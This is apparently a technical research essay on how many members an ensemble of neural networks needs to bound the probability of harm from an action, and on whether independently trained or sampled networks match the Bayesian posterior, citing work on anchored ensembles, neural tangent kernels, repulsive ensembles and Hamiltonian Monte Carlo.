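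Betting methods do better, and *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) describes them as a game. To test whether the mean could be m, a bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against m as each value arrives. If the mean is m, the bettor can't expect to gain, so the chance of ending with twenty or more units is at most one in twenty. A bettor who reaches twenty can therefore reject m with 95% confidence. If every member gives a harm probability of zero, a bettor who stakes everything each time multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m) per member and reaches twenty once (1 − m)^N falls to 0.05, which gives the zero-count limit again.

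The choice of bound can matter a lot when the data are more mixed. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tried to certify that the error rate of language models' structured answers stayed below a chosen target. At strict targets, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 configurations of model, dataset and scoring method, while empirical Bernstein certified 72 and a betting method certified 80. At looser targets, Hoeffding could outperform Bernstein.

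No such gain is available when all members give zero. Suppose a method returned an upper limit of 0.40 after five zeros, instead of 0.451. If 42% of the posterior's mass is on hypotheses that give harm a probability of 1, and the other 58% is on hypotheses that give it 0, the true probability of harm is 0.42. Five draws would all be zeros 6.6% of the time, so the method's limit would be too low more often than the 5% allowed. A limit below 0.451 requires more draws or information about the posterior that does not come from the draws.

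### Very small predictions from a few members

Members rarely give exactly zero. Let e be the highest harm probability that any member gives, and let m be the posterior mass of the hypotheses that give more than e. With 95% confidence, m is at most u. Those hypotheses contribute at most m to the posterior predictive, even if all of them are certain of harm, and the others contribute at most e(1 − m). So, with 95% confidence:

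posterior predictive harm probability ≤ e + (1 − e)u ≤ e + u

Choosing e after looking at the members does not weaken the result. If the highest value among them is 0.001, the limit is 0.45 for five members, 0.030 for a hundred and 0.004 for a thousand. It would take 332 members to show that the risk is below 1%.

A single network can easily output a harm probability of one in a million, because the 1/N limit restricts only how finely N members can measure posterior mass. At the plant where engineers understood the vessels thoroughly, nearly all the mass was on one hypothesis, and one network that had learned it could give the right answer to many decimal places. But each network's probability is conditional on its own hypothesis. If five networks each give one in a million, their average is also one in a million, but the five draws are still compatible with a 45% risk from hypotheses that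 none of the networks represents.

Greenblatt also argued for small ensembles on the grounds that a single deep network is rather like an ensemble, so samples from the posterior should differ little in practice. If each network averaged over many hypotheses internally, a hypothesis that predicts harm and has 1% of the posterior mass would add about one percentage point to every member's prediction of harm, and five members would be plenty. But close agreement among five members can't confirm this, because they would agree just as closely if each represented a single hypothesis and none represented the one that predicts harm.

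### Finding a hypothesis and weighing it

An ensemble that contains a rare hypothesis will usually give it the wrong weight. In the pump example, the hidden fault had 1% of the probability, and the correct average harm probability was 0.0108. About 95% of five-member ensembles would not contain the fault, and their averages would typically be around 0.002. Nearly all the others would contain it once and give an average of about 0.18. These errors cancel over many ensembles, but hardly any one ensemble comes close to 0.0108.

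If one of 100 members predicts harm, the exact 95% interval for the mass of harmful hypotheses is about 0.03% to 5.4%. Estimating a 1% mass with a standard error of one-fifth of its value takes about 2,500 draws, more than eight times as many as detecting it. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) cites similar advice from a standard textbook on Bayesian statistics, that 100 samples are often enough for reasonable inference but 2,500 or more may be needed to avoid discounting rare events.

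### Drawing a hypothesis that has only a guaranteed minimum

An ensemble needs many more members when the only guarantee is that the true hypothesis's posterior probability stays above a small floor. The harm bound that Bengio and colleagues prove for dependent data relies on a floor equal to δ, the chance that the bound fails, times the true hypothesis's prior. With the earlier values of 0.05 for δ and 0.2 for the prior, the floor is 0.01, and 299 draws will include the true hypothesis 95% of the time. If the prior is 0.001, the floor is 0.00005, and the same 95% chance requires about 60,000 draws.

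That 95% applies only if the floor holds, and the floor has a 5% chance of failing. To reach 95% overall, one could allow a 2.5% chance of each kind of failure, which halves the floor and raises the requirement to about 148,000 draws.

In the exploding-bandit experiment, each of the 1,024 hypotheses had a prior of about 0.001, so an ensemble would have needed some 61,000 draws to give the same assurance. Going through the whole list takes far less computation, and the experiment's exact Bayesian update in effect did this. Sampling makes sense only when the hypotheses can't all be listed.

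The floor is a worst case, and the true hypothesis will often have far more mass. A cautious bound also doesn't need the true hypothesis itself, since any member that gives at least as high a harm probability will do. But anyone who wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on favorable data has to choose the ensemble size as if the true hypothesis had only the minimum mass.

### What the cost of an error implies

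For everyday decisions, a few members may be the right number. Vul and colleagues show that when samples take time, a person who makes many choices can do best overall by deciding quickly from very few samples, sometimes just one. A slightly worse choice does little harm, and the time saved goes into the next decision. This reasoning holds only if no single mistake is ruinous.

If an action's possible harm is L times as large as its benefit, the action is worth taking when the probability of harm is below 1/L. If every member gives a probability close to zero, showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1/L takes about 3L members. This means 5 members for L = 2, 29 for L = 10, 299 for L = 100 and about 30,000 for L = 10,000. The last is infeasible for large networks that each need a full training run. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of members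 by 2.3, while lowering the probability threshold from 1% to 0.1% multiplies it by ten.

An ensemble that is used repeatedly needs more members if different actions depend on different rare hypotheses. If each of a thousand actions is dangerous under its own 1% hypothesis, an ensemble of 299 members would miss about fifty of those hypotheses. It would need about 990 members to keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%.

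However, the upper limit is a poor substitute for the probability. A utility that put 0.451 into its cost–benefit sum would reject the pump update for any L above 2.2 only because its ensemble was small. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% limits this way to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. They recommend using an informative prior for the unseen event and the full posterior distribution.

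For an ensemble, that means a prior for how much mass the harmful hypotheses have. A uniform prior gives an expected mass of 1/(N + 2) after N harmless members, or 14% for five. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" choice, gives 8%. An engineer who knows from experience that about one update in a hundred has a hidden fault might use a prior with a mean of 1% and the weight of a hundred past cases. Five harmless members would lower that estimate only to 0.95%, so it would still come almost entirely from what the engineer believed beforehand. Three hundred would lower it to 0.25%.

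Another option is importance sampling, which deliberately samples harmful hypotheses more often than their probability warrants, then corrects for the bias. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) propose in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* that people do something similar when they imagine extreme outcomes more often than those outcomes occur.

### Do other problems come first?

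Greenblatt accepted the 1/N limit but expected that, at very low probabilities, spurious warnings such as those from the confusion hypothesis would swamp the Bayesian answer. Estimating that answer more precisely would then help little.

If the confusion hypothesis has 2% of the probability, as in the extended pump example, the hidden fault has 0.98%, and an ensemble needs 305 members to include it 95% of the time. An ensemble that large also contains the confusion hypothesis 99.8% of the time. Any rule that lets a single member block an action would then block every unfamiliar update. Adding more members would not bring the average for such an update below 2% either.

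This is a good argument against going from three hundred members to thirty thousand for unfamiliar actions, but a much weaker defence of the ensembles that people train. In the same LessWrong discussion, a former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI recalled that ensembles in 2021 commonly had fewer than ten members, such as four. With four members, the upper limit on unseen mass is 53%. Spurious hypotheses would need roughly that much mass to matter more than the size of the ensemble, and Greenblatt gave no reason to expect so much.

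Greenblatt also suggested watching the 1% of actions that a model rates most harmful, which avoids relying on the probabilities themselves. Ranking actions helps with spurious warnings that affect all unfamiliar actions equally, but not with a hypothesis that no ensemble member represents. An action that is dangerous only under that hypothesis ranks no higher than a harmless one.

The argument also depends on the kind of action. When people understand a situation well, the confusion hypothesis predicts nothing unusual, so its 2% of the probability adds no noise. A hypothesis with 0.1% of the probability could then determine whether a very harmful action goes ahead, and an ensemble would need 2,995 members to have a 95% chance of including it.

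## Whether independently trained networks are draws from the posterior

Networks trained from separate random starts are independent draws from the distribution of networks that the training procedure produces. If a share q of all training runs would end in a hypothesis that predicts harm, an ensemble of N networks contains no such hypothesis with probability (1 − q)^N. The ensemble sizes worked out above apply to a hypothesis with posterior mass p only if q equals p. In very simple models, one can calculate both q and p. For real networks, the theory gives exact agreement only in limiting cases, and the evidence for rough agreement comes from experiments.

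### A model with a single weight

Suppose a model predicts y = wx, with one unknown weight w. The prior for w is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement has normal noise with variance 1. One measurement at x = 1 gives y. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for w is then normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, so the weights in an ensemble of posterior draws would be scattered around y/2 with that variance.

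The usual way to bring such a prior into training is ridge regularisation, also called weight decay, which penalises large weights. Each member minimises

(y − w)² + w²

This loss has only one minimum, at w = y/2, the posterior mean, so every member ends there whatever its random start. The variance across the ensemble is therefore 0, and members beyond the first add no information.

Members will differ if each has its own target for the penalty. Suppose member m draws a value aₘ from the prior and minimises (y − w)² + (w − aₘ)². Its solution is w = (y + aₘ)/2, so the variance across members is 1/4, half the posterior variance. The other half is missing because all the members fit the same y, even though measurement noise would have made a second measurement different.

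Adding separate random noise eₘ, also with variance 1, to each member's copy of the measured value before training can supply the missing half of the variance. Each member then ends at (y + eₘ + aₘ)/2, which still has mean y/2 but now has variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, so the members are exact posterior draws.

Leaving out the noise matters more as data accumulate. After n measurements at x = 1, the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1), but the prior draws alone give only 1/(n + 1)². With 99 measurements, the standard deviation across members would be 0.01 instead of 0.1. Adding fresh noise to all 99 targets restores the correct value. Even with one measurement, the ensemble's tails would be too thin. Weights more than 1.5 above the posterior mean have 1.7% of the posterior mass but would appear in only 0.13% of members.

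### Directions that the data leave open

With a second weight, v, the model predicts y = wx + vz. The prior for v is the same as for w, and the only measurement has x = 1 and z = 0. This measurement carries no information about v, so the posterior for v is the same as its prior, with variance 1. But v still affects the prediction for any new input where z is not zero.

Changing v changes no prediction on the training data, so training without a penalty leaves each member's v at its initial value. Training moves the weight w to exactly y in every member.

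| Training method | Variance of w | Variance of v |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.5 | 1 |
| No penalty, starts drawn from the prior | 0 | 1 |
| Ridge penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty towards each member's own prior draw | 0.25 | 1 |
| The same, with fresh noise on the target | 0.5 | 1 |

Ridge regularisation is the standard way to express a prior when training one network, but in this ensemble it removes all the disagreement about unfamiliar inputs. Without the penalty, the random starting weights act as the prior, which works only if their variance matches that of the intended prior. Starting weights with a variance of 0.01 would leave v with a variance of 0.01, and engineers usually choose that variance to make training run smoothly rather than to express a belief.

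If the measurement had no noise, the posterior variance of w would be 0 and the "no penalty" row would be exactly right. Training without a penalty is also exactly right for any linear model with noise-free data, if the starts come from a normal prior with the same variance in every direction. Greenblatt describes random starts as the prior and says successful training turns them into posterior samples, which is literally true of these models.

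### Anchored ensembles

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018) applied the idea of separate prior draws to neural networks in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. They call each draw an anchor and the result an anchored ensemble. Their theory assumes that both the prior and the likelihood are normal as functions of the weights, in which case the ensemble has the same mean as the posterior but generally too little variance.

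As in the linear example, if the prior variance is 1, a direction whose posterior variance is s has variance s² in the anchored ensemble. The two are equal only if s is 1, meaning the data don't constrain the direction at all, or 0, meaning they determine it completely. In the example, drawing the anchors for w with variance 2 and keeping variance 1 for v would also give the exact answer. But such a correction generally requires knowing in advance how strongly the data will constrain each weight, which is infeasible for most models.

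Pearce and colleagues argue that both favourable cases partly occur in networks. If a hidden unit is inactive on all the training inputs, the data don't constrain its output weight. If two hidden units switch on between the same two data points, they can compensate for each other, so the data fix only one combination of their output weights. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the researchers compared anchored ensembles with an exact Bayesian calculation for infinitely wide networks. The gap shrank as the networks became wider and more numerous, but a small difference remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units.

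They also trained ensembles of five networks to classify pictures of clothing, then showed them ordinary photographs, for which no answer could be right. The ensemble was at least 90% confident on 30% of the photographs without a penalty, 11.5% with ridge regularisation and 6.5% with anchors. The linear example suggests that ridge should do worst. But a single network with ridge regularisation was that confident on only 14% of the photographs, so most of ridge's improvement came from individual networks being less confident, and little from disagreement between them.

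### Very wide networks

The linear example has a close counterpart in infinitely wide networks. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) uses these networks to examine whether an ordinary ensemble is a posterior under any suitable prior. The relevant priors are Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process treats a function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal, and its kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs vary together.

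Consider a network that starts as the random function f₀ and trains on inputs X with targets Y, using squared error and very small steps. In the infinite-width limit it ends as

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

Here Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step that changes the output at one input also changes the output at another. The second term corrects the starting function so that it fits the data. For inputs unlike the training data, the correction is small and f₀ is largely preserved, much as v was in the linear model.

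One can draw a sample from a Gaussian-process posterior in the same way, by drawing a function from the prior and correcting it with the prior's kernel. The trained networks would be exact posterior samples if f₀ had the kernel Θ. But untrained wide networks have a different kernel, K, which is only the output layer's contribution to Θ. He and colleagues explain that, because of this mismatch, an ordinary ensemble of such networks cannot be interpreted as a set of samples from a Gaussian-process posterior, however many members it has.

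Their remedy is to add the missing randomness by giving each member an extra random function, with kernel Θ − K, that training never changes. To build this function, one draws a second set of random weights, sets those of the output layer to zero, and multiplies the rest by the network's gradients at its starting weights. This adds negligible computation. The sum of the network's starting function and the extra function has kernel Θ, and each trained member is an exact sample from the posterior for noise-free data. For noisy data, the method also adds noise to the targets and pulls the weights towards their starting values, much as in the one-weight model.

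Another remedy is to train only the output layer. This gives exact samples from the posterior whose prior has kernel K, but the earlier layers keep their random initial weights.

He and colleagues prove that, for noise-free data, the variance of an ordinary ensemble's predictions lies between those of the two exact posteriors. In an invented example with one training input and one new input, K is 1 at each input and 0.5 between them, while Θ is 2 at each input and 0.6 between them. At the new input, the variance is 0.75 for the posterior with kernel K, 0.79 for the ordinary ensemble, and 1.82 for the posterior with kernel Θ. The ensemble's variance is slightly too large compared with the first posterior and much too small compared with the second, so a claim that ensembles are overconfident needs to specify the prior.

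In tests with finite networks, the modified ensembles helped mainly on unfamiliar data. The researchers trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, then mixed the test digits with images of letters and counted every answer on a letter as wrong. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, the modified ensembles' error rate was more than 15% lower than that of the other methods. On the digits alone, they made about 0.2% more errors. On a harder photograph task, they were not clearly better at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The theory also assumes that the kernel Θ stays fixed during training, but it changes in networks of ordinary width.

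### Members that repel one another

Nothing in ordinary training stops two members from ending at the same solution. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train the members together and add a force that pushes them apart. At each step, member i moves according to

wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε [ ∇ log p(wᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) ]

where ε is the step size, and k is a measure of similarity that is largest when two members have the same weights. The first term in the brackets moves the member towards higher posterior density. The second estimates the direction in which the members are most crowded, and its minus sign pushes the member the other way. If the members are spread out exactly like the posterior, the two terms cancel and the members stop moving.

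The title's claim holds in the limit of infinitely many members, where the estimate of crowding becomes exact. A single member has no others to repel it, so it climbs to a peak. Five members can hardly represent the shape of a distribution over millions of weights, so for an ensemble of ordinary size the repulsion is better seen as a way to encourage variety.

Networks with very different weights may compute the same function, so varied weights don't guarantee varied predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore tested an ensemble trained to push its members' predictions apart on batches of training inputs. On a small regression problem with a gap in the data, it came much closer to a reference posterior computed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than ordinary ensembles or ensembles trained to push their members' weights apart.

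Results on photographs were mixed. The researchers trained ensembles on one set of photographs and measured how often an ensemble was less certain about a picture of a house number than about a familiar kind of photograph. This happened 84% of the time for ordinary ensembles and about 79% for ensembles with repelling predictions. When the researchers measured uncertainty by disagreement between members, the figures were 74% for ordinary ensembles and about 75% for the others.

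### What a growing ensemble converges to

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, prove where the members of an ordinary ensemble end up. After long enough training, the probability that a member ends at local minimum i of the loss is

Q₀(Bᵢ)

where Bᵢ is the minimum's basin and Q₀ the distribution of random starts. As the ensemble grows, the share of members at each minimum approaches this probability. The posterior mass of the same basin is

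∫ p(w) p(D | w) dw / p(D), with the integral taken over Bᵢ

The first expression depends only on how many starting points lead to the minimum. The second also depends on how well the weights in the basin fit the data and how large the well-fitting region is.

An invented example shows how the distribution of trained networks can differ from the posterior. Suppose a network has a single weight with a uniform prior between 0 and 10, and each ensemble member's starting weight is drawn from that prior. The data are equally probable under every weight in a narrow valley of width 0.1 and a wider valley of width 0.3, and practically impossible elsewhere. The narrow valley then has 25% of the posterior mass and the wide one 75%. If training moves every starting weight below 9 to the narrow valley and every one above 9 to the wide valley, on average 90% of members end in the narrow valley and 10%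 in the wide one. As the ensemble grows, its proportions converge to these percentages rather than to those of the posterior.

The proof assumes a countable list of separate minima, whereas real networks have continuous sets of them. Wild and colleagues say that a similar result would hold there, and that the dependence on initialization remains for any deep-learning architecture. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, a study of El Niño forecasts, McAfee and Barnes (2025) likewise note that ordinary ensembles don't converge to the true posterior as they grow. Their ensembles of 100 networks stopped improving at about 10 to 20 members. Such a plateau doesn't show that the average has converged to the posterior predictive, only that it has stopped changing.

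In what Wild and colleagues call a deep Langevin ensemble, each training step moves a member up the slope of the log posterior and adds random noise of a fixed strength. Given unlimited time, the noise makes the member visit each region in proportion to that region's posterior mass, so its final position is a posterior draw. The table compares this method with the others.

| Method | Prior | Condition for exact posterior draws |
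|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | The distribution of random starts | Linear model, noise-free data and equal starting variance in every direction |
| Anchored ensemble | Normal distribution over weights | Normal likelihood, and data that leave each direction either open or fully determined |
| Added random function | Gaussian process with kernel Θ | Infinite width, squared error and full training |
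| Repulsive ensemble | Any suitable prior over weights or functions | Infinitely many members and full training |
| Langevin ensemble | Any suitable prior over weights | Infinite training time |

The last condition is far from met in practice. On eight regression datasets, Wild and colleagues found no consistent winner among ordinary ensembles, Langevin ensembles and a version with both noise and repulsion. They explain this with a toy loss that has 2,000 equal minima. They started each method's 20 members from the same set of points, and all three methods took them to the same minima, where 16 of the 20 shared their minimum with no other member. The noise moved members within their basins but did not carry them to new ones. So in a realistic training time, the random starts largely determine each basin's share of the members under all three methods. The toy example also favors the ordinary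 ensemble, because with equal basins and uniform starts, each basin's share happens to match its posterior mass.

### Calling the ensemble a posterior anyway

Greenblatt's description fits Q₀(Bᵢ) rather well. Random starts that are kept only if they lead to good performance have exactly the same distribution as the starts of successful training runs. But a hypothesis in the posterior is a trained network, and the number of starts that lead to a given network depends on the training data, so the prior that Greenblatt's account implies for trained networks already depends on that data.

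Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, accept a prior of that kind openly. Empirical Bayes means learning the prior from the data, here by choosing the prior π that makes the observed data most probable:

p(D) = average of p(D | w) over weights w drawn from π

If the prior can be chosen freely, the best one puts all its mass on weights that fit the data as well as possible. Those weights all have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the maximum likelihood is one such distribution, so averaging its members' predictions gives the exact posterior predictive for that prior.

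The proof is correct, but its conclusion comes almost entirely from the learned prior. Any distribution over the best-fitting weights satisfies the theorem, including one that puts all its mass on a single network. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer five members to one, or equal weighting of the members to unequal weighting. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues say that such priors may be too strong, because they make Bayesian inference trivial. They see no conflict with the theorem of Wild and colleagues, which takes the prior as fixed.

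A learned prior would be a mistake for the pressure vessel. A clean scan is most probable if the weld is sound, so the learned prior would put all its mass on the sound weld, and the predicted risk of a burst would fall from 1.1% to 0.1%.

Another argument keeps the prior fixed and treats the ensemble as an approximation to the posterior. In variational inference, one picks a family of simple distributions and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, describe an ensemble in these terms, as equally weighted spikes at local peaks of the posterior. The prior is normal, with a variance set by the ridge penalty. They call this approximation crude because it ignores the width of the posterior around each peak.

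Hoffmann and Elster replace each spike with a normal distribution and choose its width after training. Treating only the output layer's weights as uncertain gives a formula for the width. In the one-weight model, the best width is exactly the missing variance of 1/2. The correction does not change how much each member counts. If an ensemble of two had one member in each valley of the example above, each valley would still count for half of the prediction, although their posterior masses are 25% and 75%.

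### The case for covering many basins

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that an accurate average depends more on covering several basins than on sampling the posterior faithfully. If they are right, the discrepancies above matter little. On their toy problem, 50 separately trained networks came closer to a reference posterior than a variational method confined to one basin, and adding samples to the variational method hardly helped.

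The weights of the basins matter more when their predictions differ more. In the two-valley example, suppose networks in the narrow valley give a harm probability of 0.02 and those in the wide valley give 0.03. The posterior average is 0.0275 and a large ensemble gives 0.021, which is close enough for most purposes. If networks in the wide valley give 0.9 instead, the posterior average is 0.68 and the ensemble's is 0.108. A method confined to the narrow valley would give 0.02, so covering both valleys is a large improvement, but most of the error remains.

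Wilson and Izmailov fitted a normal distribution around each separately trained solution and sampled from all of them. With the same amount of training, this clearly outperformed ordinary ensembles on heavily corrupted photographs. The method represents each basin more fully, but the number of training runs that end in a basin still determines its weight.

### Whether gradient descent samples the posterior

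A more direct defence of ensembles is that training itself behaves like posterior sampling. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a small batch of data, so its steps are noisy, like those of a Langevin ensemble. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derives the conditions under which this noise would make training sample from the posterior. The noise would have to be equally strong in every direction and at every point, and the training settings would have to give it the right overall strength. Training would then end near a given minimum with probability proportional to the evidence for it, the integral in the formula for a basin's posterior mass.

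*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that if the step size stays constant, the weights approach an optimum and then bounce around it, and that with the right settings the bouncing resembles the posterior near that optimum. This can supply the spread within a basin that a set of optima lacks, but it doesn't determine how many runs end in each basin. Standard training also shrinks the step size until the bouncing stops.

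Greenblatt also appealed to singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights make the same predictions. Its central results describe the exact posterior as the number of data points n grows. The posterior mass near a set of weights with average loss L is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) · n^(−λ)

The learning coefficient λ is smaller when the weights can vary more freely without spoiling the fit. Suppose two regions fit equally well and have learning coefficients of 2 and 3. With 10,000 data points, the first region has about 10,000 times as much posterior mass as the second, apart from constant factors. This supports the view that a network's posterior strongly favours certain solutions. But the theorem covers Bayesian learning, not gradient descent, so it can't establish that training runs reach those solutions in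 the same proportions.

Experiments give Greenblatt's position better support. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared two probabilities that a network assigns a particular list of yes-or-no labels to a fixed set of test inputs. The first is the share of training runs that produce those labels, which they estimated by training between 10,000 and a million networks on each task. The second is the posterior probability of the labels, meaning the share of networks that produce them among randomly drawn networks that classify every training example correctly. Hardly any random network does so, so they estimated this probability with Gaussian processes, an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

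The two probabilities agreed well across several types of network, variants of gradient descent, and datasets, including handwritten digits and film reviews. Posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the same tiny fraction of functions dominated under both methods. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise mainly because of the architecture's built-in bias towards some functions, rather than a special property of gradient descent. Batch size and optimiser had smaller but measurable effects.

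The share of training runs in these experiments is the quantity in the theorem of Wild and colleagues, summed over all the basins that give the same labels. The theorem allows that share to differ widely from the posterior, but the experiments suggest that on common tasks it often does not. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the estimates use the kernel K, and fully trained wide networks do not follow the posterior with that kernel.

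This is good evidence that an ensemble will contain the functions with the most posterior mass, but much weaker evidence about harm probabilities. A yes-or-no label records only whether a prediction is above or below one half, so networks that give harm a probability of 0.001 and 0.4 count as the same function. Also, when probabilities vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, estimates can correlate closely with the correct values even if many are wrong by a factor of ten, enough to turn a 1% hypothesis into a 0.1% one.

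Mingard and colleagues' comparisons would also have missed any function that had appreciable posterior mass but that training never reached. In the experiments with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, they began with functions that training had found and then estimated those functions' posterior probabilities. With squared error, they compared only functions that both methods had found.

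## How ensemble predictions compare with carefully sampled posteriors

We can test an ensemble directly by comparing its predictions with those of networks whose weights are sampled from the posterior rather than found by training. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for networks of a practical size in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. Their ensembles came about as close to the sampled posterior's predictions as a standard Bayesian approximation did, but neither came very close. Critics doubt that the samples covered the posterior.

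### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

A network's posterior is hard to sample because the denominator in Bayes' rule sums over every possible setting of the weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids computing this sum because it needs only the prior times the likelihood, p(w) p(D | w), which a computer can calculate for one setting at a time.

The method treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is −log[p(w) p(D | w)], so plausible weights lie low. Each round has four steps:

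1. Draw a random momentum m from a normal distribution, which gives the ball a push.
2. Follow the ball for a fixed time in small steps, using the slope to update the momentum and the momentum to update the position.
3. Compute the energy E, the height plus |m|²/2, at both ends of the path. Move to the new position with probability min(1, exp(E_start − E_end)), and otherwise stay put.
4. Record the position as a sample and begin again.

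A perfect simulation would conserve energy and accept every move. Step 3 corrects for the errors from finite step sizes. A sequence of rounds from one random start is called a chain. A chain that runs long enough visits each region in proportion to its posterior mass.

Step 2 takes most of the computation because the slope depends on every training example, so each small step requires a full pass through the data, or epoch. Each sample needs many steps because the path must be long enough to make successive samples nearly independent, with steps short enough to keep the simulation accurate. In the main image experiment, Izmailov and colleagues used 70,248 steps per sample. When they tried steps fifty times as long, the acceptance rate fell from 72% to 12.5%.

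The three chains, each 290 rounds long, took over 60 million epochs in total, about 2,400 times as many as training all 50 networks in the comparison ensemble. On 512 of Google's TPU chips, each sample took about an hour, so each chain took about twelve days.

### What the comparison found

The main network was a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers gave the weights a normal prior. They ran three HMC chains, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the other 240, for a total of 720. They also ran HMC on a version of the task with 100 classes and on a network that classified film reviews. In all three cases, the averaged HMC predictions were more accurate than the deep ensemble's.

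The paper uses two measures of how far a method's predictions are from HMC's. Agreement is the share of test images on which both give the highest probability to the same label. Total variation compares all the probabilities:

TV = average over images of ½ Σᵧ | p_HMC(y | x) − p_method(y | x) |

If HMC gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an ensemble gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total variation for that image is 0.1. This is also the largest difference between the probabilities the two methods assign to any one set of labels.

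The table gives the results for ordinary test images and for images that the researchers had degraded with noise, blur and other corruptions.

| Method | Agreement, ordinary | TV, ordinary | Agreement, corrupted | TV, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Single trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
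| Variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |

The variational method gives each weight its own normal distribution around a single trained solution. Langevin sampling, the method behind the Langevin ensembles described earlier, here uses small batches of data and skips the acceptance test. These shortcuts require far less computation than HMC but bias the samples. The best sampler in the table adds momentum and a step size that repeatedly rises and falls.

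The other rows should be compared with the first, because even separate HMC chains differ by 0.074. The ensemble's distance from HMC is about one and a half times as large. The ensemble is much closer to HMC than a single network is, and about as close as Langevin sampling. According to the paper's text, ensembles beat Langevin sampling on total variation for ordinary images, but in its table Langevin sampling is slightly closer to HMC.

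Matching Langevin sampling is also only weak evidence that an ensemble approximates exact Bayesian predictions. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?* tested several common approximations, including Langevin sampling and variational inference, and found that, unlike exact Bayesian updating, they update inconsistently and forget old data when data arrive in stages.

The ensemble's predictions were also consistently more confident than HMC's, while those from Langevin sampling were slightly less confident. On corrupted images, Langevin sampling behaved more like the ensemble than like HMC, so two methods that need less compute than HMC can resemble each other without being close to the posterior.

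Ensembles match HMC less closely on harder tasks. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander, 2022) compares the researchers' own ensembles of 50 networks with the published HMC samples. Agreement was 92.5% with ten classes, 71.4% with 100 classes, and 53.3% when the 100-class images were corrupted. Ensembles with dropout, which randomly switches off some of each network's units, came closer, at 94.1%, 77.2% and 61.1%. However, the researchers had tuned the dropout rate to match HMC, which requires HMC samples to compare against.

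### Whether the chains covered the posterior

All these distances are to three HMC chains, so they are distances to the posterior only if the chains covered it. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with R-hat, a statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. A value near 1 means the chains look alike. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. For the weights, most values were small but some were very large, so the chains were sampling from different parts of weight space. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no check can rule out an undiscovered region that holds most of the posterior mass.

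Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, examined the same samples on unfamiliar inputs. All three chains chose the same label on 90% of ordinary test images but on fewer than 60% for some corruptions. To see how much of this disagreement was due to chance, they simulated further chains by resampling the first with replacement, and these agreed on more than 94% of images in every case. The real chains therefore differed far more than their limited number of samples could explain, and a fourth chain would probably have added predictions that the first three lacked.

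One critic in the AI safety community argues that the chains did not sample the posterior at all. Simple functions get more of the posterior mass because more weight settings produce them. Chains can make similar predictions and still spend the wrong share of time in each basin. The critic suspects that they spent too long in small basins, whose networks generalise poorly, and cites the large R-hat values for the weights as evidence. The replies supported this argument.

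The R-hat check could fail in the earlier two-valley example, where 90% of random starts led to a narrow valley with only 25% of the posterior mass. If three chains began at random starts and each stayed in the first valley it reached, all three would be in the narrow valley 73% of the time. Their predictions would then match and R-hat would be near 1, even though 75% of the posterior mass was elsewhere.

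But a large R-hat for the weights can also be harmless. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights without changing any prediction, so two chains can end up in different copies of the same solution. In *Position*, a paper that argues for wider use of sampling, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) say that these duplicates make checks on weights uninformative, and that checks on predictions can make chains look misleadingly alike. They call better checks an open problem and say that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks with a realistic amount of computation.

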